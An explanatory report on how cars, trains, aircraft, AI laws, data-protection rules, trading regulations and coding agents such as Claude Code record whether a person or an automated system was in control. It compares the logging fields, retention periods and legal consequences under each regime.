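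A car may have been driving itself for 40 minutes before a crash, with no mode change to log in the last 30 seconds. Investigators must then be able to retrieve the record of the last activation or deactivation since the driver started the car. A missing entry can make any log of mode changes wrong, including this one, but the lane keeping system is normally off when someone starts the car, so an error cannot carry over from one journey to the next. Other systems that switch modes could likewise return to a known mode at the start of each day.

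### What changes when there is no driver

A fully automated vehicle may have nobody on board who could take over. The EU's rules for approving such vehicles are in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). As adopted, they covered vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, and cars that park themselves.

Some of these vehicles also have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only when stationary. This makes the record much easier to interpret, because the vehicle is never moving while the driver decides whether to take the wheel.

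The Commission's list of events resembles the one in Regulation 157 but adds the vehicle's position, the moment it reaches a safe stop, and messages to and from a remote operator. A footnote recommends the same 2,500 timestamps for six months. The Commission has amended its regulation since 2022, most recently in March 2026.

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations (WP.29), the UNECE body that votes on vehicle standards, adopted worldwide rules on automated driving systems. *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP report in The Korea Herald, describes two votes on identical rules. Parties to a 1958 agreement, under which countries accept each other's vehicle approvals, voted unanimously in favour. Thirteen countries, including the United States, Canada and China, voted to add the rules to a 1998 agreement, which does not provide for this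 mutual recognition.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), from the Emirates news agency WAM, puts the date about a month after the vote, while GRVA's secretary told AFP that he expected January 2027. January looks more likely for the regulation under the 1958 agreement, because Regulation 157 was also finalised on 24 June, in 2020, and took effect the following January.

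The new rules require a DSSAD in every vehicle they cover. The regulation is number 185 in the final text, according to *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rule-making. The recording requirements began as separate guidance, which the drafters moved into an annex.

The April 2026 version of that guidance covers more than handovers. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* summarises it as requiring the recorder to log when a driving feature starts and stops, when the vehicle leaves its *operational design domain* (the conditions the system is built for, such as particular roads, speeds and weather), and how it falls back to a safer state. For a vehicle with no driver, leaving that domain matters in much the same way as a handover does in an ordinary car, because the vehicle is then operating in conditions where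 nobody has shown it to be safe.

The recorder must also store continuous measurements around events such as collisions, including the vehicle's motion and sensor data. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a correction to the draft regulation that made images compulsory from seven seconds before the triggering event to seven seconds after it. If nobody was on board for investigators to question, these images may be the best evidence of what was visible.

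GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that if a vehicle has controls for manual driving, its display must show when the automated feature was switched on and off, though access to the exact times may be restricted to protect personal data. So after a crash, a driver could see whether the car had recorded the automation as active, without asking the manufacturer.

Regulation 157 doesn't yet match the newer recording provisions. GlobalAutoRegs' *EDR/DSSAD informal group status report to GRVA* records that the Swedish representative asked at a GRVA session in January 2026 whether there were plans to bring it into line. Until that happens, two cars in the same collision may keep quite different records of who was driving. The expert group on recorders has also put off deciding what crash recorders in automated vehicles must store, because it is still analysing the overlap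 with the DSSAD, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### Remote assistance

Many driverless vehicles can send a request for help to a person in a control centre. The European Commission calls this person a *remote intervention operator* and forbids them to drive the vehicle, which must still do all the steering, braking and accelerating itself. The operator may switch the automated system on or off, request a safe stop, change the route, or confirm a manoeuvre that the vehicle proposes while stationary.

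These tasks belong to different oversight modes. If the vehicle cannot move until the operator confirms its plan, that manoeuvre is under per-decision approval. If the operator is watching the vehicle's cameras and can order a stop in time, its driving is supervised. If the operator looks at the vehicle only when it signals for help, it is unattended for most of the journey. A fleet described as "remotely supervised" may therefore be supervised for only a few minutes of each vehicle's day.

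On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out many of the city's traffic lights. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis there, said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused a surge in these requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion. Waymo also said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day.

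An investigator looking into one of the stationary cars would want to know whether it had asked for help, when the request reached a person, and when the answer came back. The EU's list of events includes the request and the reply, each with a time and a position, so the investigator could see if there was a long wait. The list doesn't require the operator's identity, the images on their screen, or the number of other vehicles they were handling. These details would help the investigator tell a careless answer from an overloaded control centre. An unanswered request needs its own entry here too.

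International rules on remote assistance are less settled. GlobalAutoRegs' summary of an early 2026 meeting on the UN regulation still lists remote assistance as an outstanding item.

### Why the mode changes the legal outcome

Regulators have described the DSSAD's purpose in different ways. GlobalAutoRegs' *Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* describes the original project as paying particular attention to liability. In 2022, GRVA agreed that the main aims were to monitor safety and to identify when the automated system was in control. The session report on GlobalAutoRegs describes liability as a permitted use but not the primary goal. The same entry can serve both purposes because several laws make a person's duties depend on the mode.

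Germany's Road Traffic Act allows a driver to turn their attention away from the road while a highly automated system is driving, provided they remain ready to take over. Reading an email at the wheel may therefore be lawful while the system is driving but negligent once the driver has taken over. Section 63a requires the vehicle to store the time and position whenever control passes between driver and system, whenever the system prompts the driver to take over, and whenever it has a technical fault. The data must normally be deleted after six months, or after three years if the vehicle was in an accident. Anyone who needs the data to pursue or defend a claim after an accident can obtain it.

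The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 goes further in protecting the person in the driving seat, whom it calls the *user-in-charge*. While an authorised system is driving, that person generally cannot be prosecuted for the way the vehicle drives, although they keep other duties, such as having insurance. If the vehicle asks them to take over, the protection lasts only for a limited period after the request. Suppose that period is ten seconds and the request came at 14:02:00. The user-in-charge is protected if the car runs a red light at 14:02:06, but may be guilty of an offence if it does so at 14:02:14, even if they never touched the wheel. The record of the request is therefore as important as the record of the handover. The government planned to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027.

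In the United States, the road safety regulator NHTSA sought public comment on the draft UN rules to inform the government's position. NHTSA's own crash-reporting order, first issued in June 2021 and amended since, already requires companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or an advanced driver-assistance system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

This window catches crashes in which the system switches off, or the driver overrides it, just before impact, which might otherwise never appear in the statistics. But it also includes crashes in which a person had been driving for 29 seconds, long enough to cover 870 metres at 108 km/h. So the reports show that automation was in use shortly before a crash, but not whether it was in control at impact or caused the crash. To separate these cases, an analyst needs the exact time and cause of the disengagement.

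### Benavides v. Tesla

A 2019 crash in Florida shows how hard it can be to describe the mode even when the data survives. George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged. Autopilot controls steering and speed, but the driver must supervise it at all times. McGee dropped his phone and reached for it while pressing the accelerator. The car went through a junction at the end of the road at about 60 miles an hour and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the vehicle, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

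McGee overrode Autopilot's control of the car's speed by pressing the accelerator, but the system was still steering. Recording either "Autopilot engaged" or "driver overriding" would be accurate, but either alone would be misleading. A useful record would show separately who or what controlled the steering and the speed. Regulation 157, which doesn't apply to Autopilot, deals with this situation by requiring the car to ask the driver to take over as soon as they press the accelerator beyond a set threshold. The recorder then logs the reason for the request.

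The two sides also fought over the data. Lawyers for Angulo and the Benavides family wanted the file the car had created at the time of the crash, and Tesla said it could not find one. An expert working for the plaintiffs examined the car's Autopilot computer and found that the car had sent the file to Tesla's servers within minutes of the crash and deleted its own copy. Tesla denied that it had deliberately hidden the data. Either way, the plaintiffs depended on the company they were suing for evidence about the mode. This is a strong argument for rules like UNECE's, which make the data readable through a standard connection in the vehicle.

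In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame and asked the judge to overturn the verdict. She refused in February 2026.

The verdict suggests that knowing the mode doesn't always settle who was at fault. Both sides accepted that McGee was pressing the accelerator. They disagreed about whether Tesla should have let drivers use Autopilot on that kind of road, and whether its marketing had led drivers to trust it too much. A record of the mode could only narrow the dispute to those questions.

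### Trains

On many European trains, a person drives and a computer supervises. The European Train Control System (ETCS) calculates how far and how fast a train may go, and applies the brakes if the driver exceeds the limit.

How much the computer checks depends on its mode. In *full supervision* mode, it has the speed limits and the point where the train must stop, and enforces both. In *on sight* mode, the track ahead may be occupied, so the driver must look out for obstacles while the computer enforces a low speed limit. In *staff responsible* mode, the driver moves the train on their own responsibility, with only limited protection from the computer. ETCS also has several *levels*, which describe how the track equipment communicates with the train.

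If a train in full supervision mode hit a stationary wagon at 25 km/h, investigators would ask why the signalling system had reported the line clear. If the train were in on-sight mode, its computer could not have detected the wagon, so they would ask whether the driver could have seen it in time.

ETCS trains carry a *juridical recorder*, so called because its data may be used as evidence in legal proceedings. If the train includes its current level and mode in every message to the recorder, an investigator can interpret a brake command or a change of speed even when only part of the data can be recovered from a damaged recorder.

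ETCS also requires the driver to acknowledge certain mode changes, including the change to on sight. If the driver doesn't respond within a few seconds, the train brakes. The acknowledgement is useful evidence that the driver received the message, although a driver who presses the same button many times a day may do so without thinking.

### Aircraft

An airliner's flight data recorder stores hundreds of measurements throughout the flight. US rules require it to record whether the autopilot is engaged and, on newer aircraft, the modes of the automatic flight control system. These include the mode of the *autothrottle*, which adjusts engine power.

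The record needs to include the mode because "engaged" can mean several things. An engaged autothrottle may be holding a chosen speed, supplying fixed power for a climb, or waiting without moving the thrust levers. In the last case, it is switched on but isn't controlling the aircraft's speed.

This distinction was central to the crash of Asiana Airlines flight 214 at San Francisco on 6 July 2013. The Boeing 777 was too high on its approach, and the pilot flying selected a mode for changing altitude. Because the altitude set on the control panel was above the aircraft, the automation began a climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode that leaves the levers where the pilot has put them.

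The pilot believed the autothrottle would still maintain the aircraft's speed, but it did not, and nobody on the flight deck noticed in time. The target speed was 137 knots, but the aircraft slowed to about 103 before it struck the seawall short of the runway. Three of the 307 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew mismanaged the approach and did not monitor the speed adequately, and that the pilot unintentionally switched off automatic speed control. It also found that the complexity of the automation contributed to the crash, as did shortcomings in Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training.

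The recorder had the correct mode, and the flight deck display showed HOLD. From the mode alone, investigators might have concluded that the pilot had knowingly taken over control of the speed. They needed interviews to learn what he believed, and training records and manuals to learn why. The crew thought they were supervising a machine that controlled the speed, but neither the machine nor anyone on the flight deck was controlling it.

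## What do laws and market rules require to be recorded?

The rules for automated cars require the vehicle to log each handover between driver and software. Few other laws require this kind of record so directly. The EU's AI Act requires logs from some AI systems but doesn't specifically require them to record the oversight mode. Data protection law gives people rights that depend on whether a person took part in a decision, but it doesn't require a record of that person's part. Financial market rules come closest to an explicit mode field, because they require a label on each order or trade that distinguishes people from algorithms.

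### Article 12 of the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets its strictest requirements for *high-risk* systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, scoring people's credit and identifying them from biometric data. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The wholesaler's payment agent is probably not high-risk, because neither annex covers paying suppliers.

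The European Commission's *Article 12* sets out the logging duty in three paragraphs. The first requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Because this duty concerns design, it falls on the *provider*, the organisation that develops the system and puts it on the market.

The second paragraph names the purposes of logging. The system must be able to record events relevant to:

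- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a *substantial modification*, meaning a change that the provider's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or its intended purpose;
- monitoring the system after the provider has put it on the market;
- monitoring by the *deployer*, the organisation that uses the system.

The level of traceability must suit the system's intended purpose. The paragraph does not list which fields to record, so a provider could log inputs, outputs, errors and version numbers but leave out the oversight mode without contradicting its explicit wording.

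Only the third paragraph lists the minimum contents of a log, and it applies only to remote biometric identification systems, such as a camera system that compares faces in a crowd with a watchlist. The log must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input data that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

That last item refers to Article 14(5), which forbids anyone to act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Suppose an airport system flags a passenger and two officers check the match. The log must identify both officers, but the list doesn't require the time of each check, the images they saw, or whether one of them disagreed. EU or national law may waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum. A log with one name could therefore reflect either a lawful waiver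 or a breach, and an investigator would need a record of which oversight mode was required to tell the difference.

### Oversight, retention and the deployer's duties

The rest of Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Oversight measures should match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use, so the Act does not impose a single oversight mode. A provider could design one hiring tool for per-decision approval and another for supervised operation. Completely unattended operation would be hard to reconcile with Article 14.

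Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system's operation. The instructions must describe the oversight measures, so they are often the best evidence of the prescribed mode.

Providers under Article 19 and deployers under Article 26 must keep the automatic system logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. Neither article adds to what the logs must contain. If a hiring tool rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028, the employer may be free to delete the log from 10 July, so an applicant who learns in September that software was involved may find no log left.

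The retention duty also covers only logs that the AI system generates. If the tool ranks applicants and a recruiter approves the rejections in separate personnel software, the AI system's log does not include the approval. The employer could keep every entry the Act requires and still lose the evidence that a person made the decision.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, but the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July 2026. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The preamble to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay.

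The new duties generally do not apply to a system already on the market before the relevant date unless its design later changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by a final deadline. A private employer that installs a hiring tool in early 2027 might therefore run it for years without the logs that Article 12 describes.

### Does Article 12 require a record of the mode?

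The case for an implied duty is based on the purposes in the second paragraph. A deployer has to monitor the system against the provider's instructions. If those instructions require a recruiter to approve every rejection, the employer cannot check compliance without knowing whether a recruiter approved each one.

The reference to substantial modifications further supports this. Suppose a provider assessed its tool as one that advises recruiters, and an employer then switches on automatic rejection. This arguably changes the tool's intended purpose and may also breach Article 14. The change would then be relevant to identifying a substantial modification, so the log would have to be able to record it. The ICML paper on interaction traces reaches a broader version of this conclusion.

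The third paragraph of Article 12 is evidence against a duty to record the mode. It requires the names of human verifiers for one kind of system, which suggests that the legislators deliberately left people out of the general duty. The article also concerns how the system functions, whereas the mode is partly a fact about people. The software works the same way whether or not its supervisor is present. Finally, the article binds providers, who may not know how a customer staffs its oversight. The customer can show its arrangements through rosters, training records and work instructions.

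The argument from the third paragraph is weaker than it looks, because the list there is expressly a minimum. Article 14(5) also already fixes the oversight mode for biometric matches, so there was less need to require that it be logged. Rosters are poor substitutes because they show only who should have been present. The point about people is a good one, though, since no provider can build a log that reliably records whether a supervisor was paying attention.

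Where human oversight is part of a system's intended use, Article 12 of the EU AI Act probably requires the system to log the changes of oversight mode that it makes or can detect, such as someone turning on automatic rejection. It probably doesn't require the system to record the mode for every decision, or to keep evidence of how carefully anyone reviewed it. If a tool has no such setting and recruiters work in separate software, Article 12 may not require any record of the mode. No court can settle the question until the duties apply and someone brings a case.

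CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a draft European standard on logging from May 2026, gives some support to this middle reading. It explains traceability under Article 12 as the ability to reconstruct, from automatic logs, enough of how the system was functioning to verify that it matched the version the provider put on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The Act defines the intended purpose to include the conditions of use in the instructions. If those conditions include a recruiter's approval, operating without it falls outside the intended purpose, and the log should help to reveal this. However, the standard's definition of traceability concerns the system's functioning, so it would not cover everything the recruiter did.

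The draft also defines an event to include an expected change that does not occur. This would be useful for approvals, because a system that follows the draft could treat a missing countersignature as an event, while a log that records only what happened would not show it.

CEN's draft may also extend retention. If a hazardous situation could cause irreversible harm, the draft requires keeping the logs until someone can identify the harm and its cause. If a decision's effects appear slowly, that could take much longer than six months.

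### What the logging standards add

Once the Official Journal of the EU cites a European standard, a system that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers (a *presumption of conformity*). A provider may take another approach, but must then show that it meets the law. Many providers are therefore likely to log what the standards specify.

The international bodies ISO and IEC are developing ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on the logging of AI systems, and CEN's draft standard refers to it. In *Two standards, one architecture*, Smith (2026) writes that the international standard supplies the technical specification and the European one relates it to the AI Act. He reported in June 2026 that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and CEN's standard had gone out for comment. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now gives the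 international standard a 2026 designation but still lists the European version as a final draft. CEN's standard is planned for publication on 30 May 2027 and the European version of ISO/IEC 24970 on 14 June 2027. If both arrive on time, providers of Annex III systems will have about six months to apply them.

The version of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) that went to a vote in November 2025 has three groups of triggers for logging: ordinary operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. It mentions a user override as one kind of event, and it requires the technical documentation to specify any interaction with human controllers. Its general description of a log entry includes a timestamp, a source, an event code, the content and a severity level. The content could include the oversight mode.

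The draft also defines useful terms for describing mode changes. A *controller* is an authorised person or other external agent that monitors the system and corrects it, and a *control point* is a part of the system's interface where the controller can do so, such as a switch. *Disengagement* means releasing control points, *engagement* means taking them over, and the two together make a *transfer of control*.

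When the wholesaler's supervisor signs off at 09:40, she releases the stop button. If a colleague takes it over, the agent remains under supervision. If nobody does, the agent is unattended, and the log contains a disengagement without a matching engagement. An auditor could search for such unmatched entries automatically.

Under these definitions, control can transfer without the new controller intervening, so the entry shows only who could have intervened. The entry must also identify the controller, which may be another piece of software. The organisation chooses which events to log according to their risk, so a company that wrongly believed its agent was safe to leave alone might see little reason to log the times when nobody was overseeing it.

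### Decisions based solely on automated processing

Under data protection law, a person's rights can depend on the oversight mode. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if a law authorises them, or if the person gives explicit consent. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention, state their view and contest the decision.

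Article 22 therefore applies to a loan refusal made by unattended software, but not to an identical refusal made by an underwriter who considered the application. Supervised operation probably also counts as solely automated, at least where the supervisor watches a stream of refusals without considering any particular applicant.

The GDPR doesn't specifically require organisations to record the oversight mode, but it does require them to be able to demonstrate compliance. A bank that claims Article 22 doesn't apply because an underwriter made the decision should expect to have to prove that the underwriter made it. Guidance that European data protection authorities endorsed in 2018 advises organisations to record the degree of human involvement, and the stage at which it takes place, in their impact assessment. An organisation normally writes this assessment before the process starts, and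 it covers the process as a whole, so the assessment is evidence only of the prescribed mode.

The Court of Justice of the European Union made the question harder in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit bureau. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt and sells this score to banks. A woman who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA to give her information about her score and delete data she thought was wrong. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank made the decision.

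The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. Treating the score as only preparation would have left a gap, because Article 22 would not have applied to the credit bureau and the bank might not have known how the score was produced.

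A mode label at either company could therefore mislead. SCHUFA's log would record that software produced a score, and the bank's log might record that a clerk approved the refusal, but neither would record how strongly the clerk relied on the score. An investigator would have to work that out by comparing scores with outcomes across many applications. Suppose 1,000 applicants fell below the bank's usual cut-off and the clerks refused 990 of them. The clerks' logged approvals of those refusals would then be weak evidence that the clerks made the decisions. A more useful record would include the score, the cut-off, and the reason for each of the ten exceptions.

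In a second ruling, from February 2025, the Court of Justice considered the case of a customer who was refused a €10-a-month contract by an Austrian mobile phone company after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. If the company has changed its model since the decision, a description of the current one may not be enough, so it may need a record of the configuration used at the time.

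Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is no *meaningful human involvement* in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

Because this definition includes the word "meaningful", an approver's name alone will not prove that a decision falls outside it. However, the Act relaxes the old restriction. Organisations may generally make significant decisions automatically if they tell the person about the decision and allow them to comment, contest it and obtain human intervention. This general permission does not cover decisions that use especially sensitive data, such as health records.

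These safeguards give a lender an immediate reason to record the mode for each decision. Suppose underwriters decide applications during office hours and software decides them alone at night. Only the night-time refusals require the extra information, so the lender can't tell which letter to send unless it has recorded the mode in force at each refusal.

### Canada's rule for government decisions

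Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments' systems that make administrative decisions about people, such as whether to grant a benefit, and to systems that only support the official who decides. An advantage of covering both is that departments have less incentive to describe a decision as made by a person. Companies have that incentive under Article 22 of the GDPR because they can avoid the article by showing that a person decided.

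Before using a system, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the project at one of four levels according to its likely effect on people. The system may decide without direct human involvement at the two lower levels, but a person must make the final decision at the two higher levels. The directive therefore sets the oversight mode for the whole system.

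Departments must also document their systems' decisions. The directive doesn't list the oversight mode as a field, but the questionnaire covers closely related information. It asks whether the audit trail identifies the authorised decision-maker and the system version that supported each decision, and whether the department logs human overrides. Good answers can lower the project's impact score. A department could answer "no" to some of these questions without breaking the directive, so the questionnaire encourages these records but doesn't guarantee them.

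If the audit trail contains these items, an investigator can infer part of the mode. A named official and a recorded decision suggest per-decision approval. An empty name field, like any blank field, is harder to interpret. Canada's privacy rules generally require a department to keep personal information for at least two years after last using it for an administrative decision, which gives the person more time to challenge the outcome than the AI Act's six months.

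### Person or algorithm in EU transaction reports

Investment firms in the EU must report most of their trades in shares, bonds and derivatives to a national regulator, normally by the end of the next working day. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2017), known as RTS 22, sets out 65 fields for each report.

Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm within the firm responsible for the investment decision, such as the choice to buy a particular share. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for execution, which includes choosing the trading venue or the conditions of the order. According to the regulation, regulators need to know whether a person or an algorithm was involved because either may be responsible for market abuse.

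A person is identified by a code based on nationality and a national identifier. An algorithm has an ID of up to 50 characters, which must be unique to its set of code or trading strategy and which the firm may never reuse for another algorithm. This field therefore also records a little of the configuration. A regulator can use it to collect every trade by one algorithm, even across several markets, but cannot see the algorithm's limits or settings.

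Sometimes nobody at the firm makes the decision. Field 57 applies only if the firm trades for itself or manages the client's money at its own discretion. Under the guidelines in Better Regulation's *Block 5* (2016), the firm enters "NORE" in field 59 if a client dictated how to execute the trade. This is a good design because the regulator can distinguish a decision made outside the firm from a field the firm forgot to fill in.

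People and algorithms often execute trades together, and the firm must then decide which was primarily responsible, using criteria it set in advance. Setting the criteria in advance prevents the firm from choosing the more convenient answer after a trade goes wrong. However, the report names only one decision-maker even when the decision was shared. Two firms with identical trading desks could also report the same trade differently because their criteria differ, and the regulator would have to ask for the criteria to understand why.

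The fields identify who or what was responsible, which is not quite the same as the oversight mode. If a person was responsible, the report also gives the country of the branch that supervised them. That field does not apply to algorithms, and there is no field for anyone supervising an algorithm, so supervised and unattended algorithms look the same in the report.

These rules are likely to last for some time. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) consulted on changes to them in October 2024, but its *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting under Art. 26* (2025) proposed none. ESMA preferred to start a wider review of how firms could report the same trades under fewer overlapping rules.

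### Manual or automated orders at CME

CME Group, which runs several large derivatives exchanges in the United States, requires a simpler label. Every order sent to its electronic platform must be marked as manual or automated in a field called tag 1028. CME Group's *Point of Order Origination* defines Y as manual and N as automated. The field has been compulsory since June 2011.

CME Group's *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator* (2020) defines the two values. An order is manual if an individual enters it directly, usually with a keyboard, mouse or touch screen, and the whole order goes to the exchange at once. It is automated if a computer generates it or manages its submission. If someone types in an order and software then determines when to send it, the order counts as automated.

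The label applies to individual orders, so a trader who switches between methods must switch labels as well. If a trader buys one contract by hand and lets software sell a related one, the first order is manual and the second is automated. CME Group lets a team that runs an automated system share an operator ID, but only for automated orders. A manual order must carry the ID of the person who entered it. This helps catch some mistakes, because a manual order recorded under a team's ID must be an error.

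The firm's own audit trail must include the indicator, along with timestamps that are accurate to at least a millisecond and that the person entering the order cannot change. The clearing firm responsible for the connection must ensure that this trail is kept for at least five years and must be able to produce it when CME Group asks.

### One order under both sets of rules

Suppose Anne Morel, a trader at a Paris investment firm, wants to buy 200 futures on the S&P 500 share index for the firm's own account. The futures trade at CME, so the order must be labelled as manual or automated. The firm must also report the trade in France, because the index contains American shares that also trade on EU venues.

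Morel is French and was born on 4 March 1988. France identifies people in these reports by date of birth and the first five letters of each name, so her code is FR19880304ANNE#MOREL. The # pads her four-letter first name to five characters.

Morel enters the order at 14:02 and selects an execution algorithm, which splits the order into 20 orders of ten contracts each and spreads them over ten minutes. CME's label for all 20 is "automated". The French regulator receives Morel's code in field 57, because she decided to buy. Field 59 probably contains the algorithm's code, because the algorithm set the time of each order, but which code goes there depends on the firm's criteria.

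If the index then falls sharply, an investigator who had only CME's label might think that a machine decided to buy. The EU report would show that Morel made the decision and the algorithm chose the timing. The table compares this order with four variations.

| What happened | CME label | Field 57: investment decision | Field 59: execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morel enters the order and sends all of it at once | Manual | Morel | Morel |
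| Morel enters the order and an algorithm splits it | Automated | Morel | Probably the algorithm |
| An algorithm decides and trades while Morel watches | Automated | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| An algorithm decides and trades while Morel is at lunch | Automated | Algorithm | Algorithm |
| An algorithm proposes the order and Morel accepts it with a click | Probably automated | Depends on how the firm assigns responsibility | Depends on the firm's criteria |

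The third and fourth rows are identical, so neither set of rules distinguishes supervised from unattended trading. Per-decision approval, in the last row, doesn't fit either set well. Under CME's definition, a person must enter a manual order directly, and clicking "accept" on a computer's proposal probably doesn't qualify. In the EU, RTS 22 covers investment decisions shared by several people and execution shared by a person and an algorithm, but not investment decisions shared by a person and an algorithm. The firm's report would suggest the purchase was Morel's idea if it named her, and would omit her approval if it named the algorithm.

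### Checking the labels

Labels like these are useful only if firms fill them in correctly. RTS 22 requires firms to test their reporting, compare samples of their reports with the trading desk's records, and promptly tell the regulator about errors. The comparison can reveal, for instance, that an order labelled with a trader's code came from an account that only software uses. The AI Act has no similar duty to compare the logs with an independent record.

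CME Group warned as early as 2012, in *Manual/Automated Trading Indicator (FIX Tag 1028)*, that a wrong label could lead to disciplinary action. In March 2019, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined the bank UBS £27.6 million for 135.8 million errors in its transaction reporting. But those errors dated from 2007 to 2017, before fields 57 and 59 came into use in January 2018, so the fine is not evidence that regulators have punished anyone for naming a person where an algorithm decided.

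### How the regimes compare

The retention periods in the table apply to the underlying records. "Partly" means that the rules require a label that is related to the mode but cannot distinguish all three modes.

| Regime | What triggers the duty | Is the mode an explicit field? | How long must the records last? | Who can inspect them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Providing or using a high-risk AI system | No, though biometric identification logs must name the verifiers | At least six months | Public authorities, on a reasoned request |
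| GDPR, Article 22 | A solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects | No | No fixed period, but no longer than necessary | Data protection authorities; the person affected can ask for their data and an explanation |
| UK data protection law | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | No | No fixed period, but no longer than necessary | The UK data protection regulator; the person affected can ask for information |
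| Canada's directive | A federal department automating all or part of an administrative decision | No | Generally at least two years for personal information | The person affected, through an access request; the courts, in a legal challenge |
| EU transaction reports, RTS 22 | A reportable trade | Partly: person or algorithm | Five years | National financial regulators |
| CME order rules | An order sent to the exchange | Partly: manual or automated | At least five years | CME Group, on request |

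One decision may fall under several of these rules. The AI Act requires a bank that uses AI to score loan applicants to keep the system's logs, and lets it store them with the records that financial law already requires. The bank must also delete personal data it no longer needs. It can reduce the conflict by storing the oversight mode, who set it and the version numbers separately from the applicant's income and credit history. It can then delete the applicant's details on time and still show an auditor, years later, how many refusals the software made alone.

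## How do the logs of AI agents record approval and autonomy?

Regulators set the labels that trading firms put on orders and trades. For AI agents, the vendor mostly chooses the log fields, so what an auditor can learn about the oversight mode depends on the product. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can both log what permitted an action. This is more detailed than a "manual" or "automated" label, but it does not record the oversight mode itself.

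Both products are *coding agents*, in which a language model works directly on a programmer's files. To fix a bug, the agent makes a series of *tool calls* to read a file, edit it and run a test, and it tries again if the test fails. Most calls are harmless, but some can delete a folder or send private data to another computer. For each call, the software around the model has to run it, refuse it or ask the user first.

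### How the software decides whether to ask

The broadest control is the *permission mode*, a setting that applies to the whole session until someone changes it. Claude Code's modes include `default`, `plan`, `acceptEdits`, `auto` and `bypassPermissions`. `acceptEdits` lets the agent change files without asking for approval, and `bypassPermissions` turns off the approval prompts.

An *allow rule* is a standing approval for one kind of call, such as any command that begins with `npm test`. Users can write these rules or create them by choosing "don't ask again" at a permission prompt. A company's administrators can also impose rules on everyone.

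A *sandbox* limits what a running command can do. For example, it may let the agent write only to the project's folder and block access to the network. Since commands inside the sandbox can do only limited damage, the software can run them without approval and ask the user only about actions that need to go outside it.

One session can therefore contain test runs that nobody watched and a download that the programmer had to approve.

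### The fields in Claude Code's log

Claude Code can export its logs through OpenTelemetry, an open standard for sending logs and measurements to a monitoring system. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the reference page for this export, it logs a `tool_decision` event when it accepts or rejects a tool call. The event includes the time, the session, the tool's name, an ID for the call, the decision, and which of six possible sources the decision came from.

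| Source | What it means in an ordinary interactive session |
|---|---|
| `config` | The software decided without asking, or its attempt to ask failed |
| `hook` | A *hook*, an extra check that someone attached to Claude Code, returned the decision |
| `user_permanent` | The user accepted and chose not to be asked again about calls of this kind |
| `user_temporary` | The user accepted this call, or allowed file reading or editing for the rest of the session |
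| `user_abort` | The user dismissed the question without answering, which counts as a rejection |
| `user_reject` | The user answered "No" |

Having a separate value for a dismissed question is useful for the same reason that an expired request needs its own label. However, `user_temporary` is used both for approval of a single edit and for a standing approval that may cover every later edit in the session.

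The `hook` value is also ambiguous. A hook can be a fixed script, a web service, a prompt to a language model or another agent, so a reader can't tell from the label whether the decision came from a rule, a model or perhaps a person responding through the web service. When a session starts, Claude Code logs each hook's type and where it was configured, which helps narrow down the possibilities.

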